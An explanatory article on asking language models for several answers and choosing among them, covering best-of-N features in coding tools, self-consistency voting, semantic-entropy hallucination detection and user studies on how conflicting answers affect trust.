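# Comparing several AI answers to choose a solution: how people judge them and whether it checks correctness

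## Asking for several answers and choosing one

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same request many times, and the answers often differ. People and software use this variation by collecting several answers to one problem, comparing them and keeping the one that a person, a program or another model rates best. Engineers call this best-of-N, where N is the number of answers, and each answer is a candidate.

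Suppose an automated test fails because a shop's invoices are a cent off for some customers. A developer asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a program that reads a codebase, edits it and runs commands on its own), for four attempts at a fix. As Vaughan explains in *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N*, a guide from April 2026, each attempt starts from the same version of the code and runs in its own environment, without access to the others' work. The developer gets back four diffs, which list the lines each attempt would change. Three of them round each invoice line and then add up the results, while the fourth rounds only the total. All four make the failing test pass. The developer can apply only one, and Codex does not rank them.

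### Why the answers differ

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a score for every possible next token, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and each complete answer it produces is a sample.

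A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the front-runners. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Training material from the database company Neo4j gives an example with three possible next words. At a temperature of 1.0, "spaceman" has a probability of 66.5%, "toy" 24.5% and "friend" 9.0%. At 0.5 the figures are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%; at 2.0 they are 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not their order. Halving it squares the ratio between any two of them, so "spaceman" goes from about 2.7 times as likely as "toy" at 1.0 to about 7.4 times at 0.5.

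Answers vary modestly when the model draws a single word, but the variation compounds over a long answer because each token drawn changes the scores of all the tokens after it. An early draw may determine which file an agent opens first, and two attempts that start with different files can end in quite different patches.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the top-scoring token, does not fully remove the variation. *Temperature*, a documentation page from the model developer Cohere, says output will be identical at zero. The programming site Real Python says results still vary, which is correct for deployed systems. Servers process requests in batches of varying size, which can change the order in which numbers are added and so slightly change the sums. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is picked. Some recent models don't allow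 a temperature of zero. AWS's reference page *Claude Fable 5* says users of that Anthropic model, released in June 2026, must leave the temperature at 1.0.

With Neo4j's figures at a temperature of 1.0, four separate draws would all come out as "spaceman" about one time in five (0.665 to the fourth power). This calculation uses only the word's probability of being drawn, so agreement among repeated samples may not show that the word is right.

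### Getting candidates and choosing among them

The four diffs in the invoice case are independent samples from four separate runs of one model on the same prompt. A user in an ordinary chat can get a similar-looking set by typing "show me four different ways to fix this", but the model then writes the second approach with the first already in its context and an instruction to make it different. The variety therefore reflects the instruction at least as much as any uncertainty in the model, and counting how many approaches agree makes little sense because the user asked for different ones.

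The user can also put the same question to several models, such as one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because different companies trained them, one model may not repeat another's mistake. The usefulness of comparing their answers depends largely on how often their mistakes differ, which is an empirical question.

The easiest way to choose among the candidates is a majority vote, which keeps the most common answer even if it has less than half of the votes. Voting requires a program to tell whether two answers match. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two patches are almost never identical character for character, so someone must first decide what counts as the same fix. If the developer ignores everything except the order of rounding and adding, the vote is three to one. The agreement rate, which is the share of samples that give the most common answer, is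 then 75%.

A person can also just read the candidates and keep the one that seems best. Some tools have another model do this instead. The choice is still a judgement if that model has only the task and the candidates to go on.

An outside check uses evidence from elsewhere, such as a test, a proof checker, a separate calculation or a source. The failing test in the invoice case was a weak outside check because all four patches passed it. The tax authority's rounding rule would be a stronger check, as would a few hundred old invoices that an accountant has approved.

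People can use any of these methods of choosing no matter how they got the candidates, and they often combine these methods. For example, a developer may discard the patches that fail the tests and then pick the most readable of the remaining ones.

### Preferred, reliable, correct

Comparing candidates can answer three questions, and it is easy to take an answer to one for an answer to another.

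The developer may prefer the fourth patch because it is the shortest and fits the style of the surrounding code, and she can't be wrong about which patch she prefers. For a logo, a speech or the layout of a web page, preference may be most of what matters.

The model's reliability on this problem is how often it would be right if the developer ran the request many times. The three-to-one split is only indirect evidence of this. It estimates how often the model repeats an answer, but the estimate is rough, because a model equally likely to choose either rounding order would still produce a split of three to one or wider five times out of eight. Even an exact agreement rate would equal reliability only if the most common answer were right.

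Whether the chosen patch is correct depends on the tax rule. If the law requires the shop to round the total, the three agreeing patches are wrong and the remaining one is right, regardless of which patch the developer prefers or how often the model would produce the majority version.

If the fourth patch matches all the old invoices, the developer has good evidence that the patch is right, but almost no evidence about how the same model will do on the next bug. A model that is right one time in four can still produce one correct patch in a batch of four. Nor is a model's overall accuracy enough to show that a particular patch is correct, since a model that is right nine times in ten can still fail on this bug.

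### The feature in current tools

OpenAI added best-of-N to Codex in mid-June 2025 (Gülen, *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task*, 16 June 2025). In its announcement, preserved in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, the company described the purpose as "helping you quickly explore possible solutions and pick the best approach". OpenAI released the feature to Plus, Pro, Team, Edu and Enterprise subscribers.

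The feature has changed little since. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, the guide to the command-line version, describes an `--attempts` option that runs one task from 1 to 4 times in the company's cloud. Another command then applies the chosen diff to the developer's own copy of the code. In September 2026 OpenAI's command reference still listed the option with the same limit and labelled the cloud command it belongs to as experimental. OpenAI's developer site quotes a user of the Codex desktop app who sent a session to the cloud with two attempts, compared them later, copied the better one back to the computer and continued from there.

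Vaughan also shows how to automate the choice with a script that applies a patch, runs the project's tests and commits the change only if they pass. That workflow and the quoted user's both begin with several attempts at one task in Codex's cloud, but they use different evidence to choose one.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, can compare solutions from different models. Its documentation page *Worktrees* describes a `/best-of-n` command that gives one task to several models at once, each working in a separate copy of the project. The user then picks a winner and applies it; Cursor does not merge anything automatically. The feature dates from Cursor 2.0 in October 2025, and *Replacing 12K LoC with a 200 LoC Skill*, a talk by Cursor engineer Gomes (2026), explains how it has changed. At first, a judge model put a thumbs-up beside the implementation it rated best. In the newer version,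 a coordinating agent waits for all the runs to finish, points out which models took essentially the same approach and which contributed something unique, and offers criticism or grades. The user can also ask it to combine part of one solution with part of another. The combined solution is a new candidate, so test results for the original two do not carry over to it.

GitHub, the code-hosting company, similarly lets subscribers to its higher Copilot plans assign Copilot, Claude and Codex to one task and compare their solutions, according to its post *Pick your agent*. The post also suggests giving agents different review jobs, with one looking for edge cases and another proposing the smallest safe change. Agents used this way divide the work, so they don't produce competing answers to vote on.

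Outside programming, the clearest example is Model Council, which the AI search company Perplexity launched in February 2026. It sends a query to three models, and another model merges the replies and marks where they agree and conflict. At launch the three included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, and only subscribers to the Max plan could use the feature, according to *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*. The launch text on Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity* offers users "a higher-confidence answer". This differs from OpenAI's announcement, which described exploring solutions and picking an approach. A user can explore several approaches without becoming more confident that one of them is right.

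### How often people compare

The best survey evidence on how ordinary users check chatbot responses comes from *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026). In May 2025, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least monthly how often they took each of seven steps to verify a chatbot's response. Of these, 947 verified responses some of the time, 39 never did, and 14 always did. They most often looked for more information online, reviewed the sources the chatbot supplied, or checked what other internet users had said. The two least common steps were comparing responses from several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was.

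This is good evidence about the general public in spring 2025, but weaker evidence about anyone else. Only 8.9% of the respondents had used AI for coding in the previous month, and YouGov surveyed them before any of the features above existed. The question also covered only comparisons between chatbots, so respondents could not report asking one chatbot the same thing several times.

People often refine AI answers. Anthropic (2026), in its AI Fluency Index, used a model to classify 9,830 conversations from one week of January 2026 on Claude.ai, its chat service. In 85.7% of them, the user built on earlier replies to improve the result. The figure overstates how common refining is across all use, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges. Refining also differs from comparing, because the user works on successive versions of one answer and doesn't have to choose between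 alternatives.

Users in the refining conversations were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning as users in the others, though this is a correlation and may reflect harder tasks or more careful people. The share of users who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower in conversations that produced code, a document or another finished piece of work than in the remaining conversations. Anthropic notes that some of those users may have tested the work elsewhere, which the index would not capture.

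Even developers who run several agents at once mostly don't do so to compare answers. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft Research who regularly run coding agents side by side. They estimated that they had several sessions open, typically three, for 45.3% of their coding time. They did this to fill the time they would otherwise spend waiting for one agent to finish, and they gave the agents different work. Eleven of the 14 split up their code and tasks so that no agent would touch another's output. One had found that reconciling overlapping sessions took longer than doing the jobs in sequence would have. The group is small and comes from a single organisation, but these heavy users are the people one would most expect to run rival attempts habitually. Gomes describes the Cursor users who want parallel agents as an advanced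 minority, and gives no adoption rate.

### Four views of what the comparison is for

People recommend asking for several answers for four different reasons. Some take agreement as a sign of correctness, on the grounds that a model tends to repeat the same answer when it is right and give varying answers when it is wrong. Self-consistency, a method that takes a majority vote over the final answers of several chains of reasoning, is based on this idea. Others argue that people who see differing answers become more careful about trusting any of them. A third group holds that extra candidates raise the chance that a correct one is present (the coverage), but that only an outside check can pick it out. A fourth group values alternatives as a way to explore a problem, because they show possible approaches and trade-offs to someone who has not yet settled what a good solution would be.

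## The view that agreement between answers signals correctness

The argument for trusting agreement is that most problems can be solved correctly in several ways, all of which lead to the same answer, while different mistakes usually lead to different answers. For example, an attempt that drops a minus sign will usually end with a different number from one that misreads the question. So if several attempts reach the same answer, they are probably right.

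In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that agreement between a language model's answers signals correctness, and illustrated this with a word problem. Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and one 15 miles before the end. How far did he travel between the stops? When Google's model PaLM always took the top-scoring token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled attempts reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

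A similar argument applies to facts. A model tends to state a fact every time if it has seen it in many documents, but it usually answers even if it has not seen the fact at all. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on measuring uncertainty, describes the answers in the second case as arbitrary or incompatible from one sample to the next. It links the tendency to answer anyway to training that rewards fluent answers more than admissions of ignorance.

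Measuring agreement also requires no answer key, second model or access to the model's internals. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) adds that voting is hard to exploit because it uses no scoring model. When a scoring model picks the winner, each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong answer to score well.

### Self-consistency

Wang and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a procedure with three steps. First, the user gives the model a prompt that contains a few solved problems with the reasoning written out, so that the model also reasons before it answers (this is chain-of-thought prompting). Second, the user samples $m$ outputs at a moderate temperature, 0.7 in PaLM's case. Each output $i$ consists of a chain of reasoning $r_i$ and a final answer $a_i$. Third, a program extracts the final answers, ignores the reasoning and keeps the answer with the most votes:

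$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if output $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts votes.

Counting final answers while ignoring the reasoning estimates how likely the model is to give each answer. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of reasoning that lead to the answer. The right answer can have the larger total, spread over many less likely chains, even when the single most likely chain ends in a wrong answer. But counting does not check the reasoning. In another of the paper's examples, two samples correctly agree that Albany, Georgia, is not the largest Albany in the United States, although their population figures are not quite right.

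Wang and colleagues tested the method on Google's UL2, LaMDA and PaLM and on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They sampled 40 answers per problem, repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results. They compared this with a single answer produced by always choosing the most probable token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems with numerical answers, and on StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

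| Model | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote of 40 | StrategyQA, one answer | StrategyQA, vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 | 7.3 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 | 27.7 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

Voting helped everywhere, but more on the numerical problems. That fits the hypothesis, because wrong numerical answers can differ from one another, while wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. The two sets of problems also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

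Weighting each vote by the probability that PaLM assigned to the output, adjusted for length, gave 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K, practically the same as the 74.4% from plain counting. The model gave its right and wrong solutions similar probabilities, so the useful information was how often an answer recurred. Agreement also rose with accuracy on GSM8K, and the researchers suggest treating low agreement as a sign that the model's answer is unreliable. Most of the benefit of voting came from the first 5 or 10 samples.

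These models are obsolete, but voting has also worked well on a more recent one. Komiyama and colleagues compared ways of choosing among five answers from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The majority vote was right 85.4% of the time. None of the other practical methods, which included reward models (models trained to score answers) and a language model acting as judge, did better than 82.9%.

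### The arithmetic of a vote

Take the simplest case, a question with two possible answers and a model that gives the right one with probability $p$. For an odd number of independent samples $n$, the vote is right if more than half of the samples are:

$$P(\text{vote right}) = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about panels of voters, shows that adding votes makes the majority more likely to be right when $p$ is above one half and less likely when $p$ is below it. With $p = 0.6$, a vote of 5 is right 68% of the time, a vote of 11 about 75% and a vote of 101 about 98%. With $p = 0.4$, the same votes are right 32%, 25% and 2% of the time.

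With many possible answers, the correct answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one to win the vote. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time and its errors fall evenly on twenty wrong answers, each with a probability of 3%. If ties are broken at random, a vote over 5 samples is right about 68% of the time, the same as the two-answer model with $p = 0.6$. A vote over 11 samples is right about 91% of the time, which is better than the two-answer model because the errors are split among many answers.

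Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured how much this matters using existing logs from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small Meta model. The model had answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times, and a single sample was right about 27% of the time. It gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45% of them. So more than half of the problems that voting solved were ones the model usually got wrong.

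How many samples a vote needs depends on the gap between the two most common answers. A proof in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that if the model can give $A$ different answers and the most common one leads the next by a probability of $\gamma$, then a vote of $K$ samples returns the most common answer with probability at least

$$1 - (A-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

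The chance of missing the most common answer thus shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, but slowly if the gap between the two most common answers is small. Komiyama and colleagues give an example in which a model answers 111 with probability 40%, 1 with 25%, 2 with 20% and 702 with 15%. The gap is 0.15, and the formula guarantees 95% reliability only with 364 samples or more. This guarantee is conservative, and by a normal approximation about 80 samples are enough. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that in the hardest cases the number of samples has to grow as $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the gap, so halving the gap means four times as many samples. Four attempts at a bug fix are therefore enough to identify the model's most common answer reliably only when that answer is far ahead of the others.

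### What two matching answers tell a user

These results describe accuracy over many votes. A user who has two matching answers to one problem wants to know how likely that answer is to be right, and Bayes' rule is the way to calculate that probability.

Let $p$ again be the chance that a sample is right, and let $c$ be the collision rate, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are the same wrong answer. Two independent samples are both right with probability $p^2$, and then they agree, because the problem has one correct answer. They are both wrong with probability $(1-p)^2$, and then they agree with probability $c$. A right answer never matches a wrong one. The chance that the answer is correct, given that the samples agree, is therefore

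$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2 c}$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $c = 0.1$, this is $0.36 / (0.36 + 0.016)$, or 96%. A second answer that matches the first therefore raises the probability of correctness from 60% to 96%, which is a strong argument for asking twice. Results are more mixed for other values.

| Chance that one sample is right | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 1$ |
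|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 82% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

In the top row, agreement can lower the chance that an answer is right. A model that is right 30% of the time and has a collision rate $c$ of 0.5 is right only 27% of the time when two samples match. Rearranging the formula shows that agreement raises the chance of being right only if $c$ is below $p/(1-p)$, which is 0.43 at $p = 0.3$. A model that is right more than half the time always meets this condition.

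The minimum value of $c$ depends on the kind of question. For a yes-or-no question, $c$ is 1, and for a multiple-choice question with four options, it is at least one third. If the answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, $c$ could be close to zero. The developer with the invoice bug effectively has a question with two possible answers, because each patch rounds either the lines or the total. If the model picks the right order 60% of the time, two matching patches have a 69% chance of being right.

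The formula assumes that the samples are independent. Separate runs of one model on one prompt come very close to this. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions of Llama-3.2-1B on the same problems and found a correlation of only about 0.0007 between attempts at a given problem. A second answer in the same chat, however, is not independent of the first.

It also assumes that $p$ and $c$ describe the problem at hand, but users usually know only an average at best. Suppose half of a model's problems are easy, with $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.3$ and $c = 0.5$. Overall, the model is right 60% of the time, and matching answers are right 79% of the time. On the hard problems, matching answers are right only 27% of the time, and the user may not know which kind of problem she has.

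The StrategyQA results show that difficulty varies this much. If PaLM had been right with probability 0.75 on every question, a majority vote over 40 answers would have been right more than 99% of the time. The vote was right 81.6% of the time, so on nearly a fifth of the questions, PaLM's most common answer must have been wrong or its answers must have been almost evenly split.

The argument depends on $c$ being small for the problem in question. Drawing the samples independently does not reduce $c$, because it depends on how the model's wrong answers are distributed. Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that $c$ rises when a model reasons before answering. Asking different models may lower $c$ if their mistakes differ.

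### Answers in ordinary prose

Self-consistency needs answers that a program can match exactly. Wang and colleagues noted that it could extend to open text if someone found a good way to measure whether two texts agree. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) connects the two cases. It treats self-consistency as a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older technique from machine translation and related fields that picks the candidate most similar, on average, to all the others:

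$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g(y, y_j)$$

If the similarity $g$ is 1 for identical final answers and 0 otherwise, the formula is a majority vote. With a looser measure of similarity, it can also choose among summaries or translations.

Most work on free text has used agreement to flag doubtful answers instead of choosing a winner. In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales proposed checking each sentence of a passage against other samples from the same model. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators judged 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate. For each passage, the researchers drew 20 more samples at a temperature of 1.0 and scored every sentence by how well the samples supported it. In the best-performing variant, another model read one sample at a time and judged whether it supported the sentence. Each "no" counted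 as 1 and each "yes" as 0, and the sentence's score was the average.

The researchers measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a method ranks false sentences above true ones. Because 73% of the sentences were false, random ranking would score 73. The best variant scored 93.4, against 87.5 for the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. Its scores, averaged over each passage, had a correlation of 0.78 with the human labels. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the model compared the passages with real Wikipedia text instead of with the other samples. Comparing samples therefore gave much, but not all, of the information that a source would have given, though the test used an old model that made up a great deal.

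The other influential method is semantic entropy. Entropy is a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the difficulty with applying it to text is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" look like different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning first. They sample ten answers to a question and ask a model whether each answer, read in the context of the question, implies the other. Two answers go into the same group if the implication holds in both directions. If $P(C_i)$ is the probability of group $C_i$, the semantic entropy is

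$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i)$$

In the simpler, discrete version, $P(C_i)$ is the share of samples in the group, so anyone who can see the answers can compute it. Ten answers that all mean the same thing give an entropy of 0. A split into groups of eight, one and one gives 0.64 with natural logarithms, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of question sets and models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. If one picks a correct and an incorrect answer at random, semantic entropy rates the incorrect one as more uncertain 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed without grouping and 50% for guessing. For longer texts, they split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer those questions afresh three times.

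The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these answers in different groups and wrongly reported uncertainty.

Farquhar and colleagues say semantic entropy detects confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, as when a model names a different target for the same drug from one sample to the next. They say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. In terms of the previous formula, semantic entropy finds errors with a low collision rate.

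Later work mostly fixes problems with the measurement. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to estimate the entropy from few samples and to quantify the uncertainty of that estimate. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) points out that newer models write longer answers, which rarely imply each other in both directions, so nearly every sample ends up in its own group. The discrete entropy is then about the same for every question and no longer separates good answers from bad. The paper instead measures how similar each pair of answers is, without sorting them into groups. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026), which follows SelfCheckGPT, combines several modules, one of which scores words by how often they or close synonyms appear across the samples.

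The broadest comparison so far is *OpenHalDet* by Li, Fang and colleagues (2026). It tested 16 detection methods, including SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, on 17 datasets ranging from trivia to code and tool use, with four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. How well a method worked depended on the task and the model. Collecting the evidence a method needs, such as extra samples, often took most of the computation. A result like the 79% above therefore applies to short factual questions and models from 2023, and anyone who wants to use agreement on another task has to measure how well it works there.

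### Stopping, abstaining or sampling more

Agreement can be useful even if nobody treats it as proof. A system that handles thousands of questions can answer those on which its samples agree, and decline the rest or send them to a search engine or a person. As long as agreement correlates with accuracy, the answers it gives will be more accurate on average. Farquhar and colleagues also tested this use and found that refusing the questions with the highest semantic entropy improved accuracy on the remaining questions.

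A system can also draw more samples when the answers disagree. Komiyama and colleagues sample one answer at a time. After each, they calculate how many times more likely the votes so far would be if the leading answer were the model's most common one than if it weren't, allowing for answers that have not yet appeared. They stop when this ratio passes a chosen threshold or when they reach a maximum number of samples. Three matching answers may be enough on an easy problem, while sampling continues if the vote is close. With GPT-OSS-20B on the 500 mathematics problems that Bay and Yearick also used, an average of 3 samples per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed 10, and an average of about 10 matched a fixed 100.

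The rule does reduce sampling, but it stops once it is sufficiently clear which answer the model gives most often. Three identical answers end the sampling equally quickly whether they are right or wrong.

### What the vote estimates

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, build their account of self-consistency on this point. For any prompt and settings, a model has an answer distribution: a list of the answers it could give, with the probability of each. Nobody can read the list directly, but sampling estimates it in the way that a poll estimates the views of an electorate. In the paper's terms, voting is a Monte Carlo estimator, which means an estimate made from repeated random draws:

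$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}(y_i = y) \;\to\; p(y \mid x) \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

The paper calls $p(y \mid x)$ the true answer distribution, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer. This distribution describes how often the model produces each answer, not how likely each answer is to be correct. More samples give a more precise estimate of it, but they improve accuracy only to the extent that the model's most common answers are correct.

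The account also explains when a lead in the votes means something. If $\hat{p}_1$ and $\hat{p}_2$ are the shares of the two leading answers, the paper takes a gap of more than

$$\hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_2 > \frac{1.16}{\sqrt{N}}$$

among $N$ samples as good evidence, at the usual 5% level, that the leader is the model's most common answer. For 40 samples the threshold is 0.18. For four it is 0.58, so the three-to-one split over the invoice patches, a gap of 0.5, falls short. The formula is meant for large samples, and it is lenient, because it treats the two shares as independent although every vote for one answer is a vote the other did not get.

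The distribution of answers also depends on the sampling settings. Across models from six families, Li and colleagues found that raising the temperature made single samples less accurate but made votes over many samples more accurate, often with the best results near 1.0. With few samples, a lower temperature worked better because the votes settled sooner. They then adjusted the temperature during sampling, lowering it when the top two answers were close and raising it when one was well ahead. This brought small gains, such as a rise in Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on competition mathematics from 51.8% to 53.2% with 40 samples. Extra agreement gained by lowering the temperature is therefore no evidence that the answer is right.

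Bay and Yearick prove that when a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, the accuracy of the vote falls towards zero as the number of samples increases, even if the model sometimes gives the right answer. For example, if the correct answer is 1 and the model answers 111 with probability 40% and 1 with probability 25%, a single sample is right one time in four, but a vote of several hundred samples is almost never right.

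## The view that seeing several answers makes people more careful

When a vote returns 111 as a model's most common answer, users learn that six in ten samples gave something else only if they read the samples. People who recommend showing users several answers say the main benefit is that users who have seen a model contradict itself stop taking its first answer for granted.

A chatbot normally gives one fluent reply with supporting details, and the reply looks the same whether the model would repeat it every time or one time in ten. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, argue that users who see only such replies may picture a knowledgeable expert rather than a program that draws words from a probability distribution. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, give the example of asking ChatGPT which country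 has the highest life expectancy. It sometimes answered Japan and sometimes Hong Kong, the correct answer for 2023. A user who asked once would get one of the two by chance and have no reason to doubt it.

Older AI systems that sort things into categories can show a confidence score beside each result. Lee and colleagues point out that a single score does not work well for a long answer, which may mix true and false statements. However, anyone comparing two answers can see when they disagree, for example by naming different countries.

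The developer with the invoice bug could benefit in the same way. If she asks for one patch, she will probably get one that rounds each line, and she may never realise that the order of rounding matters. If she gets four patches and one differs, the difference shows her that there is a question to settle. This helps if it makes her look up the rule, even if she has no view on which patch is right.

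### When the warning appears

Disagreement can warn a user only if it occurs, and the quantities from the previous section show how often it does. Let $p$ again be the chance that a sample is right and $c$ the collision rate. If the first answer is wrong, a second independent sample will differ from it unless it repeats the same mistake. If the first answer is right, the second will differ whenever it is wrong:

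$$P(\text{disagree} \mid \text{first wrong}) = 1 - (1-p)\,c \qquad P(\text{disagree} \mid \text{first right}) = 1 - p$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $c = 0.1$, the second sample differs from 96% of wrong first answers and 40% of right ones, so the warning is useful but often false. For the invoice bug, where only two answers are possible and $c$ is 1, the figures are 60% and 40%. Disagreement then proves that one of the two patches is wrong but gives little indication of which. If a model usually makes the same mistake on a question, with $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$, the second sample differs from only 19% of wrong first answers, so the user gets the fewest warnings on the questions where the model is most consistently wrong.

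These figures assume that the user notices the disagreement and reacts sensibly to it. Only experiments with people can show whether that happens.

### One, two or three passages

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They first collected 60 pairs of answers from ChatGPT (the September 2023 version of GPT-3.5) to 20 questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. Most often, one answer just paraphrased the other. In other pairs, the answers differed in the number, content or elaboration of their supporting details, or gave different main answers.

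The researchers recruited 252 English speakers in the United States and Britain and asked them which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The correct answer was the United Kingdom, which about 20% of people in a pilot study knew or guessed. Participants first answered unaided, then read one, two or three short passages, each naming either the United Kingdom or Germany. The passages came from ChatGPT, but the researchers had edited them to give parallel details, so that a passage about British universities had a German counterpart. There were 14 combinations of number, correctness and order, with 18 people in each. Participants could not look anything up. Afterwards they answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale.

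People who read conflicting passages rated the AI lower. In a regression that controlled for other features of the passages and participants, disagreement lowered the rating by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23). The effect is small, but it appeared with both two and three passages, and the unadjusted averages were also lower when passages conflicted. One participant asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?" Others thought the AI still understood the subject because its reasoning seemed sound.

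In the same kind of regression, disagreement raised comprehension scores by 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers analysed the groups separately, the gain was 0.11 for two passages, and there was no significant effect for three. They suggest that two conflicting passages are hard enough to make people read more closely but still manageable, while three are too much to compare in detail. Readers of three passages also tended to count how many gave each answer. One was confident in the answer "Germany" because it "came out twice out of the three passages".

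The comprehension result is much weaker than the ratings result. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed, and the gain appeared only after the regression adjusted for the share of correct passages. The design had already balanced that share at an average of half in both groups. Two passages also disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so a regression cannot cleanly separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having one correct passage instead of none.

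The results for the individual questions are another reason to doubt this view. The first question was about the country, so people who had read only about Germany and answered "Germany" got it wrong, however carefully they had read. The second was about a detail that changed with the country. Only the third was about a detail that was the same in every passage, which makes it the best test of careful reading, and disagreement had no significant effect on how well people answered it.

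### Who changed their answer

Lee and colleagues also counted how many participants switched from their first answer to the one in the passages. The table adds up their figures for people whose first answer differed from the answer in all or most of the passages. The top row includes people who read only one passage.

| What the participant read | Began wrong and switched to the right answer | Began right and switched to the wrong answer |
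|---|---|---|
| Every passage gave the same answer | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two of three passages gave the same answer | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When nothing contradicted the AI, almost everyone followed it, including 18 of the 19 people who had known or guessed the correct answer and then read only wrong passages. People were considerably less likely to follow the AI when a single passage contradicted it. This is the study's best evidence that visible disagreement makes people less willing to defer to a model.

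The dissenting passage kept some people from giving up a right answer, but it kept a similar proportion from correcting a wrong one. Participants became more reluctant to follow the AI without becoming better at telling when to follow it. The counts are also small. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed is about 0.07 for people who began with a right answer and about 0.01 for those who began with a wrong one.

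More than two thirds of the participants who started with the correct answer switched to the majority's wrong answer, even though the correct one was still in front of them. Participants who noticed the conflict said they chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, or that matched what they already believed. None of these reasons is evidence from outside the passages, and the participants' accounts don't show how often such judgements lead to the correct answer.

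Lee and colleagues then resampled their data to simulate models with accuracies from 50% to 98%. Reading two passages improved comprehension at every accuracy level, and the gain grew as accuracy rose. Reading three reduced comprehension until accuracy came close to 100%. Disagreement between passages probably doesn't cause the gain from reading two, because passages disagree less often as accuracy rises. If two passages are right or wrong independently, they conflict half the time at 50% accuracy but only about 4% of the time at 98%. Perhaps people remember correct facts better after reading them twice.

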